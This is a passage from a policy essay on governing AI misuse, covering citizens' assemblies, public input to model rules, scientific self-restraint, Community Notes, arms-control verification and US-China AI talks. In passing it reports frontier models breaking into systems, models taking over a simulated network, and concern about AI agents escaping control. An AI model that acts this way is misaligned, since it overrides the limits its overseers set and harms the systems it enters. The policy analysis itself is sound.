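2. The organisers drew 40 of those volunteers, giving a better chance to people from groups with too few of them. About 49 percent of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 38 percent of the final group.
3. Over the first weekend, experts and two members of parliament briefed the participants and answered questions.
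4. Over the second, the participants chose five main issues, drafted proposals in small groups and voted on the final wording.

They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal task force against AI-assisted cybercrime and an independent body to audit how AI is used. In the questionnaire, 81 percent had already said they were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, a higher share than for any other problem listed. The organisers, a university centre, offer the proposals only as a "working basis" for later debate, and no Swiss authority seems to have adopted any of them.

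#### Taiwan's assembly and its fraud law

Taiwan's government ran its own assembly in March 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, officials sent 200,000 text messages at random and got 1,760 usable replies. One afternoon, 447 people met online in 44 groups to discuss how to deal with deepfakes and false information. They answered the same questions before and after the discussion.

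Support for most of the strict measures fell. Support for suspending AI systems that break information standards dropped from about 90 to 84 percent, and the share who wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms dropped from 83 to 56 percent. Hearing the other side apparently made people more cautious. The group was not very representative, though. Fewer than 1 percent of the text messages led to a usable reply, and 88 percent of the participants had been to college.

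People disagree about whether the assembly changed the law. In an interview on archive.tw (2025), Audrey Tang, digital minister when the assembly met, credits it with two laws that the legislature passed within months, one on digital signatures and one on fraud. The ministry says only that the results fit a fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. In 2023, before the assembly met, Taiwan had also ordered platforms to verify financial advertisers, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025). The assembly probably made a stricter law easier to pass, but ministers were already moving in that direction.

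The law did hamper fraudsters. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calculated that the fines for unverified scam advertisements could exceed its profit in Taiwan, so it hurried to verify every advertiser. In its own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29 percent in markets that required it. The ministry claims much larger falls, of 96 percent for investment scams and 94 percent for impersonation, but it had also introduced its own scanning system and a portal for public complaints. Meta's staff found that the blocked advertisements ran more often in other countries. The assembly contributed by showing legislators that voters would accept the law's identity checks and fines.

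### Letting the public write a model's rules

Some AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In the best-documented experiment, in 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions (Huang, Liao et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Anthropic then trained a model to follow the rules that won.

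Counting votes would have let the largest group decide everything. Instead, software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each rule by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. A rule that 95 percent of A and 40 percent of B support has the backing of 77 percent of all voters but scores only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40), while one that 80 percent of each group supports scores 0.64. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to roughly 85 percent support in each group.

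*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces this problem, because a large minority that votes together can block a rule. But a religious minority making up 5 percent of one group could unanimously reject a rule and hardly change the rule's score. The method also drops whatever the two groups disagree about, which may include the questions that most need an answer.

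The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

Its effect on misuse was even smaller. The public could vote on how the chatbot talked but had no say in what the company did with its users' conversations. One participant proposed that "The AI should report illegal activity", and the researchers removed the suggestion before the vote because the model couldn't report anything. That was a reasonable technical decision, but whether an AI company should report dangerous users has been one of the main disputes about misuse since the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

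OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked sample answers to delicate questions, and researchers compared their rankings with those of a model applying OpenAI's published rules. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, and it did not show participants the final wording.

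OpenAI also wrote that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. Its limits on help with weapons are near the top, so the public has the least influence over the rules that matter most for misuse, and the company still decides what those rules are. This is defensible. One reason for caution, which OpenAI's reviewers gave, is that someone judging a single answer can't easily see whether a looser rule would let a propagandist manipulate millions of people.

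### Is participation too slow and too easy to ignore?

Ireland has often used citizens' assemblies but has struggled to start one on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in its first report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in its second, in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI companies can release several new models in the time a government takes to invite people to an assembly.

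Most of that delay comes before the assembly meets. Taiwan's assembly met for one afternoon, less than seven weeks after experts had reviewed the reading material. Given the delay, it makes sense to ask assemblies questions whose answers will last. Forty people can't keep track of which models are dangerous from month to month, but they can decide how sure a company should be before it sends a user's messages to the police, and that decision would still be useful in five years.

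The more serious problem is that governments can ignore an assembly's recommendations. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter". He then rejected some of its 149 proposals, and his government and parliament weakened many others. Ireland's assembly on abortion had far more effect. In 2017 it recommended ending a near-total ban, and the following year the government put the question to a referendum, in which 66 percent of voters agreed. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region has gone further and set up a permanent citizens' council. The parliament has to debate the recommendations of the council's assemblies and give reasons for rejecting any. An assembly on AI should have at least that guarantee before it begins.

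A citizens' assembly can't catch criminals, even if governments listen to it, and supporters mostly argue instead that it could build public trust. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that Americans want action on AI but don't trust the government or the companies to take it, and that consulting the public could rebuild some trust. This matters for misuse because identity checks and monitoring affect millions of honest people, who may resist rules they had no part in making. The evidence for this is limited. Trust in Taiwan's digital ministry rose by about 9 percentage points among the people who took part in its assembly, but nobody measured whether it rose among the rest of Taiwan's 23 million people.

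### Can scientists and engineers restrain themselves?

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous research before any law required it. The best-known case began in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

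In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Nobody in the West is known to have broken the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules graded by risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The group agreed to keep putting off the riskiest experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

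They had several reasons to comply. The field was small, and the people asking for restraint were its leaders, who were giving up their own experiments. Many worried about infecting themselves or their staff. They also expected politicians to write harsher rules if they did nothing, and lawyers at the meeting warned they could be sued if anyone was hurt.

The rules became binding in two ways. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made them a condition of its grants. That same year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of local residents heard evidence from both sides. The residents recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council turned their advice into a law that, unlike the federal rules, also covered private companies.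 This is a better model for public participation than most assemblies on AI, because the council had the power to act and the riskier work stopped while the residents deliberated.

Asilomar is weaker evidence about misuse than about accidents. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt only with accidents, which the participants wanted to avoid. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, its biological weapons organisation, which a letter in a journal would not have stopped.

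#### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to do this before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also banned it, but they set no penalty.

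The norm restrained nearly everyone in the field, but one scientist, He Jiankui, broke it. Several American researchers knew about his plans. Some advised him against going ahead, but none raised a public alarm, and there was no obvious authority to tell. A Chinese court jailed him for three years in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. A professional norm would be more useful against misuse if colleagues who heard of a plan had somewhere to report it and legal protection for doing so.

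#### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Like the 1974 letter, it was a warning from insiders about their own field. But Berg and his colleagues ran laboratories and could stop their own experiments immediately, whereas if an engineer at an AI company refuses a task or resigns, the company can give the task to somebody else.

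Earlier protests had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of the strongest models for six months, but no leading company did.

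It is hard to tell what "Pacing the Frontier" has changed. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, but the break-ins by their own models had given them another reason to do so.

#### Codes and licences

Software engineers already have professional codes of ethics, but these seem to have little effect by themselves. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 168 students and professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, made no detectable difference to their answers.

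Licensing would give professional standards more force, because a professional body can take a licence away. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes that AI engineers should have to qualify for a licence, as doctors do, and be liable for malpractice. An engineer who switched off a safeguard on an executive's orders would then risk their career. If they refused, they could tell the executive that any licensed replacement would face the same risk.

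Licensing AI engineers works only if the law reserves certain decisions for licensed people. American states offered software engineers a licensing exam from 2013, but few jobs required the licence, and the exam closed in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. For AI, a legislature could start with a few decisions, such as approving the release of a model that gives real help with weapons. The profession would also have to agree on what a careful engineer does.

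Governments can also get around a profession. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions, but states have continued to find doctors who will. North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline such doctors, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board couldn't. Licensing would probably restrain a company's staff better than a ruler's, and it would not restrain a criminal who downloads an open-weight model.

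### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers correct misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. A volunteer writes a note, other volunteers rate it, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The idea is similar to the one behind Anthropic's experiment, but Community Notes runs continuously.

The software tries to explain each rating as a sum:

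rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these values from past ratings, so nobody has to label anyone left-wing or right-wing. X publishes a note if its quality score reaches about 0.4.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. They rate notes 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful. The baseline rating is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. If the 90 rate a note helpful and the 10 rate it unhelpful, giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 explains every rating exactly. Its quality is therefore zero, and X doesn't show it despite its 90 percent support. If all 100 rate a note helpful, viewpoint explains none of that support, so the note's quality is 0.5 and X shows it.

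Notes work well once they appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts and estimated that a note cut later reposts by 46 percent, but reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12 percent. This implies that only about a quarter of the sharing (12/46) was still to come when the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear evidence that introducing the system reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and they too attributed this to the delay.

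The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that X had published fewer than one in ten of the notes volunteers wrote. Many of the rest were presumably poor, but some were accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election that had accurate notes, and found that 209 did not show them to all users. Requiring agreement between opponents keeps out partisan notes, but it also holds back true ones on divisive subjects.

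Community Notes on X deter careless people more than professionals. Thomas Renault and colleagues (2024) found that people were 80 percent more likely to delete their post once it had a note. But a propagandist or fraudster can simply post again from another account, and a swindler who works through private messages never gets a note. Misusers can also attack the rating system. In simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025), a coordinated group of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress accurate notes they targeted. AI makes it cheaper to run such accounts and to have them spend months posing as raters with opposing views, so X would need better proof that each rater is a separate person. Signed records of where a picture came from would help honest volunteers write notes sooner.

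#### Exposing the powerful

Outside investigators have done more against governments than against anonymous criminals. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, checks the phones of journalists and activists for spyware. In 2021 Amnesty International and an international group of news organisations reported that clients of NSO Group, an Israeli company, had used its Pegasus spyware against reporters and dissidents. Citizen Lab reviewed Amnesty's methods and found them sound. That November the US government restricted exports to NSO, making it harder for the company to buy American technology.

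NSO kept selling, and some of the governments that had used Pegasus denied it. The investigators could expose the abuse, but only a government could impose the export limits. AI surveillance may also be harder to investigate. Pegasus left traces on victims' phones, but a system that reads purchased location data runs entirely on the government's computers, so investigators would depend on leaked documents, court records and insiders willing to talk.

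## Can states hold one another to limits?

A government can prosecute a fraudster on its own territory, but it has much less control over a hacker abroad or a foreign developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model. In those cases it depends on other governments, and each of them will want some assurance that the rest are keeping the same rules. States faced the same problem with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they agreed to very different amounts of verification for each.

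### Three treaties and their inspectors

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 | 1975 |
| What it bans | Getting nuclear weapons, except for five states that had tested one before 1967 and that promise to pursue disarmament | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Making or keeping germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful purpose |
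| Who inspects | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for nuclear material | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which visits military sites and private chemical plants | Nobody |
| How a major case came to light | Exiles revealed secret Iranian sites in 2002 | Syria gassed civilians in 2013, before it joined, and again afterwards | Soviet scientists defected from 1989 |

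The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the most useful precedent for AI, because it covers private companies that mostly make harmless products. Members declare the plants that handle certain chemicals, and the OPCW inspects more than 200 of them in a normal year. A company may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Members have also destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they declared, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

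Many governments also wanted inspections for biological weapons and spent years negotiating them. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a hidden weapons programme and might learn the secrets of American drug companies. Both objections also arise with inspections of AI.

### How cheating came to light

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and accepted IAEA inspections. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that the government was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors gained access to Natanz in February 2003. They later found traces of enriched uranium there, and by November they had established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. The inspectors followed up the tip well, but they had needed it because until then they had mostly accounted for material at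 places Iran had told them about.

Syria was outside the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. It joined under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and it used sarin again in 2017. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites, far more than Syria had declared.

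For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. According to a June paper in AMC Insights (2026), a series on arms control from Uppsala University in Sweden, states don't make such demands when a great power backs the violator, as Russia backed Syria.

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded Biopreparat, its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a more senior official, reached the United States in 1992.

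Routine inspection exposed none of these programmes first, but inspectors sometimes catch a state cheating on their own. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Inspections of known sites also push a cheating state to build secret ones, which costs more and involves more people who may talk. Any inspectorate for AI should therefore give company employees a safe way to contact it directly, and member states should promise asylum to those who need it.

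### Did the nuclear treaty stop anyone?

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined, may deserve credit, but selection bias makes this hard to establish. Countries choose whether to join, and those that don't want the bomb lose nothing by signing, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing.

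Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want a nuclear bomb and will try to build one whatever they sign. The other 80 join the treaty, and so do four of the 20. Then 4 of the 84 members (about 5 percent) try to build a bomb, compared with all 16 non-members. The treaty looks extremely effective, though it has changed nobody's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They used each country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members. Non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members had a 1.14 percent chance. If those chances held for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of the members.

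CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from an American think tank, replies that the true effect may be impossible to identify. The comparison works only if researchers can measure everything that influences both whether a state joins the treaty and whether it builds a bomb. The most important influence is whether its government wants the bomb, and governments that do have reason to hide it. There are also very few cases, and historians disagree about when some programmes began, so recoding a handful of events can change a result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

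The essay still calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible so far. Their own checks suggest that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The treaty probably restrained some countries, though nobody knows by how much. What restrained them matters just as much for AI. Membership came with inspections, help with nuclear power, pressure from the superpowers and, for some countries, an American promise of protection. A new AI treaty would have few of those at first.

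### What an inspector can recognise, and what else they see

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) have a theory of why states managed to limit some weapons and not others. They examined 24 technologies, from machine guns to satellites, comparing how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use and how widely armed forces and businesses use each technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, an inspector who gets close will also see many other things worth knowing.

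| | Few uses, so an inspector learns little else | Many uses, so an inspector learns a lot else |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the superpowers agreed limits and checked them by satellite | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited tonnage and relied on each country's own intelligence |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: the NPT needed intrusive inspections, and states accepted them | Anti-satellite weapons: three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989 |

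Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone". They also put drones and cyber weapons there.

The history of rockets suggests that states can agree to limits more easily when they can tell weapons from civilian technology, because the technology changed while the two superpowers stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch pads, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger, so the Americans could tell them apart by satellite. They dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides reached a deal.

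Anti-satellite weapons proved harder to limit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The superpowers signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalled, so bad relations can't easily explain the lack of progress on satellites.

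The theory has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe categorised the technologies by their own judgement, and only two cases fall in the most favourable category. The biological convention also exists even though they place modern biotechnology in the dead zone. They reply that the convention has no real verification, and the Soviet programme supports their point.

The fear that inspectors will spy is old. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, beginning with the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The two sides differed only on the number of inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, and the Americans wanted at least seven. Khrushchev regarded inspection largely as a cover for espionage, and his concern was reasonable, since a team looking for traces of an underground explosion could also look at whatever stood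 nearby. That summer the two governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but did not ban underground tests.

#### Where AI fits

AI models belong in the dead zone. An inspector can't tell from a model's weights whether its owner means to repair a hospital's software or break into it. Models are also spreading throughout business and government, so inspecting one closely could expose military plans, customers' data and the developer's most valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems to defeat attempts to limit military AI. They suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour instead, while accepting that nobody could then respond to a violation until the damage was done.

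Large computing clusters are more promising. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs power lines and cooling equipment visible by satellite. An outsider still can't tell whether it is training a medical model or a cyber weapon, but enforcing a limit on size doesn't require knowing that. Naval treaties similarly limited the tonnage of battleships regardless of where they would sail. States could plausibly verify a cap on the size of clusters or training runs, but not a ban on training models for hacking. However, a cap also blocks harmless work, which makes it harder for states to accept.

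Better tools might reduce the secrecy problem. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that they could show that a state or company is keeping a rule without exposing its secrets. In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts applied the same idea to nuclear weapons, designing instruments that would measure a warhead behind a screen and show the inspector only a red or green light. Each side had to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the instrument, and no treaty has used one. States would need the same assurance about a chip that reports on its own activity.

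### Proposals for checking limits on AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicted that AI treaties would share several problems with nuclear ones, such as tracking dual-use equipment across a whole country. It also predicted that governments would be less willing to pay for checks, because AI security was then a low priority. The break-ins of 2026 may have started to change that.

#### An inspection agency

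Proposals for an international AI agency usually follow the IAEA model. The June paper in AMC Insights instead proposes combining the model of the OPCW, chosen for its experience with private industry, with that of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests with a worldwide sensor network. The new body would watch data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would routinely visit the biggest sites and would inspect others when a member asked or the data looked unusual. An unexplained jump in computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government would have to accuse a great power or its allies.

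The automatic trigger is the best part of this design because it addresses what went wrong over Syria. But a host government could still refuse entry, and no powerful country has agreed to share live data about its power grid, which would be very useful to an enemy planning an attack.

A September paper in the same series, AMC Insights (2026), found that past agreements often, but not always, checked the most dangerous weapons most closely. It concludes that an AI agreement could set extra monitoring requirements for frontier models, and that this is more feasible than making inspections more intrusive. States might sign such a modest agreement, though it would catch fewer cheats.

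#### Declared training runs

States could agree to declare every training run above a certain size. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might check the declarations.

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
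3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the fingerprints.
4. They repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the declared run really produces those fingerprints.

If a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 of the declared chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. They would miss any chips the country never declared, so the scheme also needs a reliable register of who owns the world's advanced chips.

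Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose such a register in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Some of them belong to groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. Their plan would track chips from the factory to the user, require sellers to check their customers, and build limits into the chips. They acknowledge that some of this hardware isn't ready, and they don't assume governments want it. Better training methods weaken any fixed cap on computing, so an expert panel would lower the cap whenever a model reached a given standard with less computing than its predecessors.

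#### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between the United States and China to pause frontier AI development. Each side stays in the agreement as long as its gains from cooperating at least equal the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating. The leading country loses less by pausing than it might fear, because the follower advances partly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it catches up.

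But a pause gets harder to keep as computers improve. Suppose the strongest permitted model took 10^27 operations to train, and a state that is cheating has hidden chips that can do 10^26 a month. It could train a model that large in ten months. If its hidden computing power doubles every year, the same training would take two and a half months by the end of the second year. Rivals who need three months to notice and respond would be safe at the start of the pause but not two years later.

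Gan calculates that an agreement in which both sides also do verified safety research would stay workable for just over two years, or more than two and a half if monitoring cost half as much. Those figures depend on many assumptions about two secretive governments.

#### Red lines and a compact

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that AI should never do or be used for. Red lines suit a technology in the dead zone because they concern behaviour. They would add little to the law on weapons, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make a plague with any tool. They would add more where no treaty exists, for example by ruling out AI attacks on hospitals in peacetime.

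A more practical version may be a compact on extreme risks among the few countries that have frontier developers. They could promise to test whether models can help with biological weapons or hacking before release, protect model weights from theft, and warn one another of serious incidents. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised such risks but imposed no duties. Members of a compact could give other countries a reason to join by restricting trade in advanced chips with those that stay out, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did with ozone-destroying chemicals.

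### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Some critics think comparing AI with nuclear weapons leads governments towards the wrong institutions. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI also has no scarce ingredient like plutonium. Finally, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, so inspectors have no single step to prevent.

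Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for a scarce ingredient. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The essay argues that smugglers have still got them into China, that Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. It recommends building instead on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for airlines.

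The American defence policy think tank NIPP (2026) argues more harshly that the US and Chinese governments both made a "category error" in their July 2025 AI statements by treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. It sees a contest between industries for chips, factories and skilled people. It thinks China is behind in several important areas and gains from slowing everyone else down.

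The critics are right about most models. Nobody could count files that millions of people have already downloaded, and the US government's attempt to stop encryption software at the border failed. The critics are less convincing about frontier models. The 1995 crackdown on ephedrine suppliers showed that a chokepoint can be worth using even if it doesn't last, and AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up.

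Its alternative also has a gap. Aviation standards work because almost every airline wants to land safely, but they do little to stop a hijacker, who has no interest in complying. Misuse of AI is closer to hijacking than to a faulty landing. NIPP's suspicion of China is a good reason to insist on checks, but it applies mainly to limits on development, because an agreement to prosecute people who attack hospitals wouldn't slow either country's industry.

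Others writing in AI Frontiers think a slowdown could be verified without futuristic technology if the United States and China gave auditors full access to their main AI companies. This might well detect cheating, but it would also give each side an excellent view of the other's research, which is the problem Khrushchev raised.

### Agreements aimed at misusers

A cap on training would not by itself prevent much misuse. Criminals use models that are already trained, and the models that took over AISI's simulated network would still exist if every country stopped training tomorrow. A freeze would stop things getting worse, but states need agreements about people, model weights and warnings to deal with the misuse that is already happening.

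#### Criminal law and extradition

A hacker is safest in a country that doesn't treat the attack as a crime or won't hand over the attacker. About 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention of 2001, whose members outlaw the same computer crimes and help one another collect evidence. China and Russia never joined. More than 70 states have signed a newer UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human-rights groups dislike it because governments can use it to request evidence about any offence that carries a sentence of four years or more, which in some countries includes insulting the ruler.

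Neither convention was written for AI, though ordinary laws against hacking and fraud apply whatever tool the criminal uses. States could extend this approach to weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw attempts by private groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require countries to outlaw knowingly supplying an AI system for that purpose. Many governments have been slow to carry out the 2004 resolution, so a new one would need a deadline, as well as money and experts for poorer countries.

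Extradition is harder, because China and Russia don't hand over their own citizens. A treaty can instead require a country to either extradite suspects or try them itself. The United States and Cuba agreed to do this with hijackers in February 1973, even though they were rivals with no diplomatic relations. Hijackers had seized more than 130 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972 and taken many of them to Cuba. Hijackings of American airliners almost stopped in 1973. The agreement wasn't the only cause, because American airports had begun screening all passengers a few weeks before it.

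Such agreements work best against criminals whom neither government has an interest in protecting. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Xi Jinping told President Trump that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced good results, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Fraud committed with AI would be a natural next subject for cooperation. Such agreements will not stop hackers who work for an intelligence service.

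#### Keeping model weights from spreading

In January 2025 the US government announced that exporters would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. The rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

An international version would have to address both publication and theft. States could agree that developers must test a model for help with mass-casualty weapons before releasing its weights, and must withhold the weights if it fails. China would have to agree, and it may have its own reasons to do so, because terrorists and criminals can use a Chinese open-weight model against China too. The companies would also need to be involved. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than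 governments can write rules, and that their decisions about releasing models directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

States could easily promise not to steal one another's model weights, but the promise would be hard to rely on. Good security would protect a model better. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to hack companies for commercial secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese attacks over the following year, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

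### The US–China dialogue

The most important talks in 2026 concern warnings. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. China's foreign ministry described the same arrangement as a dialogue on AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

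Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the United States and China had discussed misuse, including cyberattacks by private groups, as well as AI agents that escape control. But the White House document did not specify how the communication channel between the two countries would work, who would run it or which incidents would count, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

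Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel could be used when an AI agent gets into computers in the other country without permission. Each government would first need laws that make its own companies report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other government, and technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted there, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

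The United States does not yet meet Triolo's first condition, since it has state laws on reporting but no federal one. A channel can also fail when the two sides need it most. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A warning system helps least when a government is behind the attack. It could still prevent a disastrous mistake, for instance if criminals attacked a power grid from servers in the other country and the victims mistook the attack for an act of war.

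On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test models before release and keep humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US government tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

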